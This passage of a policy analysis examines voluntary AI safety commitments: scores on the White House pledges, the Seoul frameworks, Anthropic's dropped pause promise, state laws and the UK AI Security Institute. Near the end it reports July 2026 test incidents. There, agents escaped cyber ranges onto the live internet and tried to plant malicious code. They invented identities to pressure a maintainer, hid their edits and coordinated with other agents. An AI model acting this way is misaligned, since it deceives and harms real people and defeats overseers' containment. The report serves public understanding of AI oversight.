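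The duty required companies to answer questions about parts of the July promises, particularly weight security, where the public could see least. But it did not require them to be safe. Until official testing guidance existed, a developer had to report the results of any dangerous-capability tests it had conducted, and a developer that had conducted none would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not prevent a company from releasing a model after reporting a bad result. The department planned to keep the answers confidential, so they would not have helped anyone outside government judge whether a company was keeping its promises.

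President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the department proposed the rule. This removed the federal duty to report and left nobody in government checking the companies' commitments. The commitments did not depend on the order, and the companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. No such federal regulation has, but the commitments do not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that California's SB 53 or European law has now replaced some of them.

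### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by four university researchers, is the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the commitments. It scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme, each based on an excerpt from the eight commitments. The researchers used only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

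Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which meant that researchers with the same evidence could not always tell whether a company had met them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Averages calculated from the team's scores for each company show a wider gap on most of the frontier safety commitments.

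| Commitment | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers | Apple | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 57% | 21% | 0% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 38% | 25% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 71% | 6% | 0% | 34% |

Signing early probably does not explain the difference. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Inflection's result supports their view, since the company signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, and averaged 74%. The forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, but its members are also the large developers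 most likely to have safety teams already.

Weight security had the lowest average of all eight commitments, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The higher figure includes Palantir, which received full marks by default in the detailed scores because it was not, to the team's knowledge, a frontier developer. Those default points also account for all of the September group's 13%. Ten other companies, including Meta, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider threat programme.

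Default points raise other scores too. A company whose flagship model did not generate audio or images received all four points for labelling such content. Those four points and the three for weight security make up half of Palantir's 14. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how many promises the companies acted on.

### Broken promises or missing evidence

A zero in the study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, either because a company did nothing or because it did the work but did not disclose it. Adobe, for example, tests its image generator internally but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks the tests covered.

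A score of zero reveals more when the company had promised to publish the information. A zero for weight security reveals little, because the companies had not agreed to describe their defences and a detailed description might help a thief. Still, at least one developer had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

The reporting commitment is different because companies promised to publish information, and it calls for the results of adversarial testing. Amazon described how it had red-teamed its Nova models but did not give the results. That looks more like a broken promise than missing evidence, unless Amazon could argue that Nova was not powerful enough to be covered.

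Meta came closer to admitting a shortfall. A spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not specifically test whether its models could replicate themselves, a danger named in the July text. Meta said it did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might be an early sign of the same ability. Meta too could have argued that its models fell outside the scope, and the wording is so loose that even an admission does not quite settle whether a company broke its promise.

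High scores can also mislead, because the indicators cover whether a company tests its models and for which dangers, but do not measure the quality of those tests. OpenAI received full marks for testing, based partly on its published report on its o1 model. Yet an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for an earlier model, GPT-4o, before knowing whether it was safe to release. According to the newspaper, OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week.

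The scores also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what companies were doing before they signed and scored no company that had stayed out. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with hundreds of other chemical firms, but almost every leading American AI developer had signed the White House commitments. xAI was an exception, but one company is too few for a control group. MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signers a year later and found more red-teaming and more watermarks on AI-generated content. The Benton Institute's summary of that article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, says it was still unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

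### Convening without a lever

By the tests in the previous section, the commitments were closer to a network than to a hierarchy. The government started the arrangement and its officials drew up the terms, but a company could refuse to sign without being fined, and nobody could penalise a signer that did nothing. The network was weak, because the text gave the White House and the companies no joint work after the signing and neither side had much to withhold from the other. Companies could not decline to report under Executive Order 14110, which made it a hierarchy, though a limited one.

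The scores for sharing information show the limits of convening companies. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through the testing agreements they signed with the institute in August 2024. The researchers did not count the Commerce Department's survey, whose answers were not public. The survey relied on legal compulsion and the agreements relied on a government body with its own testers, both of which the July event lacked.

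Convening the companies still had some value because it was quick and produced a public list of dangers that the White House could reuse in the order and researchers could later use to score the companies. It might have achieved more with little extra effort. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment, differ according to a company's role in the industry, and require evidence that the public can verify. They suggest, for example, that each signer report publicly after six months on what it has done about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. If the White House had asked all the signers for something similar in 2023, a company with nothing to report would have had to say so or visibly miss a deadline.

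## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies' own safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, whereas the White House had not set companies a deadline in 2023. The 16 included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Four more companies joined later.

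### What the companies promised

The text, which is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats all eight White House commitments in one paragraph as current best practice. The rest is new. Each company agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
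- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
- carry on developing or releasing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold

If no safeguard could achieve that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to guide a science graduate through making a nerve agent. Its testers find that a new model can do this, so the company adds a filter that blocks such requests. If the testers can still get the instructions, the company has to improve the filter or not release the model publicly. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft.

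This went much further than the White House text, under which a company could find a dangerous capability and release the model anyway. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

The two host governments had little authority over the signatories. Companies were supposed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but none of the 20 companies was headquartered in Britain and only two were headquartered in South Korea. The hosts could invite companies and publicise their promises, but the US government had the best claim to be consulted about OpenAI's thresholds. A company that signed and then published nothing faced bad publicity at worst. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*,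 compared six ways of governing AI and considered voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest in institutional design.

Governments also made a commitment at Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. Such thresholds would have let the public measure every company against the same standard. In the frameworks that the leading developers have published since, each company still sets its own thresholds.

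Later summits had other priorities. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit, but under the Seoul text nobody was assigned to check them there. The Paris leaders' declaration was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it. At New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had expressed similar priorities in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, where he linked safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. The New Delhi commitments may be useful, but they did not strengthen the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

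### Who published a framework

Three signatories had frameworks before the summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after developing it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI followed within a few months, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 11 frameworks in March 2025, just after the deadline. By December, METR had added a twelfth, from Nvidia.

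| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), OpenAI |
| By March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) |
| By December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) concluded that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to honour their commitment. The eight include IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. At least two of the eight, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral, were still behind in the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies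 on evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu had no framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so some of the eight could argue that they had nothing to publish. That is a weak excuse for a company that chose to sign. Naver and G42 both published, though neither was obviously closer to the frontier than Mistral.

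The summit probably caused some companies to write frameworks. The number of companies with one rose from three to 11 in ten months, and much of the increase came from companies such as Amazon and Cohere that had shown less interest in catastrophic risk than Anthropic. The deadline may also have affected the timing of revisions. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the Paris summit was a week away. Still, METR had been promoting the idea since 2023 and the three leading developers had already adopted it, so frameworks would probably have spread somewhat without a summit.

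Signing made no visible difference in China. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed. Chinese developers already had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, and Zhang and colleagues note that 17 of them made separate safety commitments at home in December 2024. These developers may have seen little reason to satisfy the British and South Korean governments as well.

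Some of the published frameworks also did not meet all the Seoul terms. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 documents. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count may be slightly too low, since the Seoul text allows thresholds based on something other than capabilities. But it suggests that fewer than a third of the signatories had put the central promise into their own policies, and one of the six removed it soon afterwards.

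### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for a model that passed a certain capability level. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

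Early revisions kept the promise but loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and disclosed four small departures from its own rules, including a round of tests finished three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it used its third level of safeguards for the first time and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that this level had to stop. The company argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the relevant risks. It attributed none of these changes to a government.

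Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most clearly for a model that could help a well-funded team create a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such a model will not make an attack of this kind significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use, and policy advice on how to detect such threats.

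Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but slower laboratory studies had not clearly shown that they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. For example, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

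These rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. But it makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners.

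The new terms resemble the most successful strategy in the simulation by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, where companies kept a pledge with rivals that had also pledged and raced against the rest. This result gives some support to conditional promises. But in the simulation, everyone knew who had pledged, and a company that cheated could expect punishment. Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, often with poor information about its rivals, and nobody can penalise it for deciding wrongly.

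Many outside observers thought that Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows gradually because no fixed threshold forces a decision. It is less clear whether the company also broke its Seoul commitment. Signatories could change how they met the agreed outcomes if they explained why, and Anthropic explained at length. But they could not change the outcomes themselves, and withholding a model with intolerable risks looks like part of those outcomes.

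The revision also added some useful disclosure requirements. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and under some circumstances outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The reports could show that a model's safeguards fall short of the company's own recommendations for the industry, but they would not oblige the company to stop.

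Government inaction is a more plausible cause of the change than government pressure. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over usage restrictions in the same month, but that dispute was about what the military could do with existing models, and the company did not cite it. Anthropic had expected that by the time its models became dangerous enough to need the most expensive safeguards, governments would help to provide them and would require the same of its rivals. By its account, safety had made little progress at the federal level. This explanation deserves some suspicion, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise has an interest in blaming others. Still, the problem is real, since only a government or a binding agreement could have assured Anthropic that its rivals would pause too.

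### Rivals in the other frameworks

OpenAI had already allowed for competition in its second *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI presented the clause as a way of responding to changes at the frontier, but Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism at the time.

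Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a similar comparison in ordinary release decisions. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, its own release probably adds little risk.

The reasoning holds if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain toxin, because withholding a second one protects almost nobody. It works less well when the new model is even slightly better than those already available, or when companies use each other as the benchmark. One developer can relax a safeguard because of a rival's release, and the rival can then cite that weaker standard to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than its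 rivals limits this spiral only if OpenAI can tell how protective they are.

No government seems to have asked for either provision. OpenAI added its clause three months after President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty. The revocation might have made the clause easier to write, but OpenAI explained the clause by referring to its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

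Other revisions made the frameworks broader. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, and extended some of its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of powerful models. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributed the revision to work with outside experts, including some in government, and to lessons from earlier versions. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, and described its risk management process and internal governance in more detail.

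OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had found that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical threshold even during development. The immediate causes of the rewrite were a test result and an accident, although OpenAI was also facing more outside scrutiny.

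### Two state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text and takes effect a year later. The two laws turn the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty for large frontier developers, and add a duty to report accidents.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
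|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Describe in detail how it will test for catastrophic risk |
| Holding back a model | Required if risk stays above the threshold | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
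| Accidents | No deadline for reporting | 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

The state laws make the framework binding, but each company still sets its own thresholds. If the framework contains no promise to pause, the state has none to enforce.

The fines are tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Delaying a leading model by a month could easily cost more than $3 million, so the laws probably rely more on publicity, lawsuits and the embarrassment of an official finding. The laws are fairly secure for now. Zhang and colleagues note that, despite a December 2025 executive order, the federal government generally cannot override such state laws without an act of Congress.

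A company has a reason to put less in a legally required framework, because breaking it can bring a fine. Anthropic handles California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code, while the *Preparedness Framework* continued to cover practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents lets a company keep ambitious voluntary promises without exposing all of them to legal penalties, but it also makes those promises easier to drop.

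Anthropic's main argument for ending its promise to pause was that it could not act alone. The company welcomed laws like SB 53, so it would be unfair to blame that law for the change, which came eight weeks after it took effect. Such laws have most clearly affected how much companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Meta and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders, for example, could overrule the company's safety advisory group.

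The frameworks also influenced the laws. GovAI describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and European legislation, and Anthropic counts this influence among its policy's successes. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm makes a voluntary promise to avert a law. In this case, the companies' promises instead gave legislators existing practices to require, and showed that developers could follow them without going out of business.

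### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all of them attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms others could verify, and none of them offered to stop before the others.

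Anthropic then moved first, with a small slowdown. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that postponing the training run would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

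No law required either measure. The company had said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, so it was using that freedom, and its decision is not evidence that the old promise had survived. Government may have had an indirect influence, because Amodei was also trying to persuade legislators to act, and a company that asks for a legal slowdown is more convincing if it has already accepted some delay itself.

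The same essay outlined legislation under which developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the one it was willing to accept if the law also bound its rivals. The two are not strictly comparable, because the voluntary wait applies to every new frontier model and the proposed legal one only to large advances.

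## Public funding and model access in the United Kingdom

Britain could not order American companies to hand over their models, so it spent public money on becoming useful to them. In mid-2023 the government began building the Frontier AI Taskforce to evaluate the most advanced models. On 2 November, as the Bletchley Park summit ended, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, now AISI. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government gave the institute the task of testing new models before and after release. Sunak also committed to investing in safe AI development for the rest of the decade.

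The AI Security Institute (AISI) received an extra £120 million in the October 2026 budget, almost two years' worth of its regular annual funding of £66 million. Several of its leaders came from the companies it tests. AISI lists Geoffrey Irving, who has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist, and Jade Leung, who ran OpenAI's governance team and also advises the Prime Minister, as chief technology officer.

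Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Early access to unreleased models and priority use of public supercomputers probably make up for part of the lower pay. Companies work with AISI because its staff produce useful findings, including dozens of vulnerabilities identified in models before release. Access helps AISI attract the good staff whose work gives companies a reason to grant it, so if AISI lost access, it could eventually lose staff too.

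### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

Accounts of the Bletchley agreement differ. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said developers had agreed at the summit to submit new models to the institute. The government described the commitments more loosely, announcing that leading companies backed the institute and that Google DeepMind had agreed to partner with it, which need not involve submitting every new model.

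By May 2024, Politico had reported that the institute could not get some developers' models to test before release. In a report on how Britain governs AI, the committee expressed concern about these accounts, Computer Weekly noted. In *MPs on AI*, Rowe described any refusal as a breach of the summit agreement. The committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld its models.

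Publicity was about the only penalty the government had. Naming the companies would have required no money and would have forced each to explain what it thought it had promised. But the institute relied on the companies' goodwill, so it had a reason not to embarrass them.

Access seems to have improved after that. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. That total does not separate the models AISI tested before release from those it tested afterwards.

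### Memoranda with three developers

The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a memorandum records the parties' intentions without creating legal duties. AISI has its own agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

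The memoranda cover much more than safety. OpenAI (2025) presented the one it signed in July 2025 as a way to speed up the adoption of AI and help deliver the government's plan for economic growth. Google DeepMind signed in December 2025 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AISI. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company undertakes to:

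- give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models
- exchange information with AISI about capabilities, including signs that progress is accelerating
- give British scientists priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome
- explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, with Google Cloud
- seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum

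In the memorandum, the government mostly promises to collaborate. The agreement runs for 36 months, creates no financial commitments and is not legally binding. "Priority technical access" could mean several weeks with an unreleased model whose safeguards Google has switched off, or a few days with the finished product. The memorandum also does not specify what happens if AISI finds a serious danger.

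Under one clause, taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for government contracts. This protects rival suppliers, but it also prevents the government from rewarding Google for giving AISI good access. The government could still require safety test results from every bidder.

Safety and sales can still affect each other informally. In 2025 the department responsible for the institute that tested Google DeepMind's models also wanted an education tool and civil service software from the company. Officials in that position might hesitate to press a complaint about access, even though the memorandum does not require them to keep quiet.

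### The Alignment Project and company money

AISI also pays for research outside government. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The project offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in any discipline.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would be £450,000.

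One of the grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. In another project, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems.

The backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, several charities, and four companies that develop or sell advanced AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. AISI gives a figure only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average grants.

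OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects, and AISI oversees the selection, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. The conflict of interest is limited because the grants pay for general methods rather than tests of OpenAI's products, and taxpayers provide AISI's core funding. AISI might still be reluctant to offend a donor before the next round. Another objection is that companies need alignment research to make their products reliable, so the public is paying for some work the companies might otherwise have had to fund themselves.

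The companies have a much larger share in the government's biosecurity plans. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million to a new laboratory and the government would contribute £100 million, so the companies could supply two-thirds of the total. The model credits techUK described probably cost the companies less than their face value. Scientists who build their work around one company's model may also find it hard to switch.

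AISI depends on the companies more for models than for money. It could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million from its own budget, but only the developers can give it access to their unreleased models.

### What the tests have found

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% by 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task meant for an expert with up to ten years of experience. The success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40% over two years. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

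Safeguards also improved between one generation of models and the next. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. But they got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and some companies' models were better protected than others.

AISI probably deserves some credit for the improvement, since its staff report weaknesses to developers and suggest fixes. It is hard to say how much, because the companies employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent scandals, and there is no comparison group of similar developers that never worked with AISI. The measurements are still valuable because the public gets figures on dangerous capabilities from a source other than the companies selling the models.

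AISI's advice has since become more pessimistic. In a November 2026 letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes its view that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham cited the letter when he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI. AISI may therefore have some influence through the ministers it advises as well as through the flaws it reports to companies.

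### The accidents of July 2026

None of the models in the December 2025 report had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, two models attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It did 122 runs across seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. The following breakdown is based on figures in AISI's *Incident Report*.

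| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

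One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so the rate of nine runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it found no evidence of resulting harm.

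The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the tests with tools designed to catch an agent exceeding its task.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the challenge wrongly appeared to be solvable only by exceeding its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything needed for the intended solution. Staff had not told them to stay off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. AISI also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

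It has since made several changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges.
- New monitoring will follow tests as they run and be able to block actions outside the task.
- Staff will check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.
- AISI is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

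It also told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and planned an independent review by METR. No law on frontier AI required it to publish any of this. The accident shows a risk of privileged access. Testers learn more from a model without filters than from the public version, but the agent they are testing is also more dangerous if containment fails. A government that promises to check companies' precautions therefore needs outside review of its own testing.

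### The White House intervenes

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. An American official explained that the developers were American companies and that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

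AISI lost only part of its model access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, though not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, and by 12 October AISI was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic had to choose between a voluntary arrangement with Britain and a request from its own government. Neither was binding, but the White House had more ways to make refusal unpleasant. Earlier in the year it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The US government was a third party to the British arrangement, yet it cast the "shadow of hierarchy", the threat of state compulsion that influences voluntary cooperation. AISI had spent money for three years to make its relationships with developers worthwhile for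 both sides, but this gave the US government no reason to allow access.

### A law still to come

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In reply to the committee that had complained about access, it promised to consult on binding rules and to give AISI a statutory basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* found neither a bill nor a consultation 20 months after the original promise. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that the government's May 2026 legislative programme did not include an AI bill.

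The threat of legislation faded between 2024 and the spring of 2026, while AISI went on testing models. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm concedes less as a law becomes less likely. Yet AISI's access did not shrink in those years, which suggests that companies valued its findings, or at least its good opinion, for reasons other than fear of UK legislation. They may also have been thinking of regulators elsewhere, particularly in the European Union.

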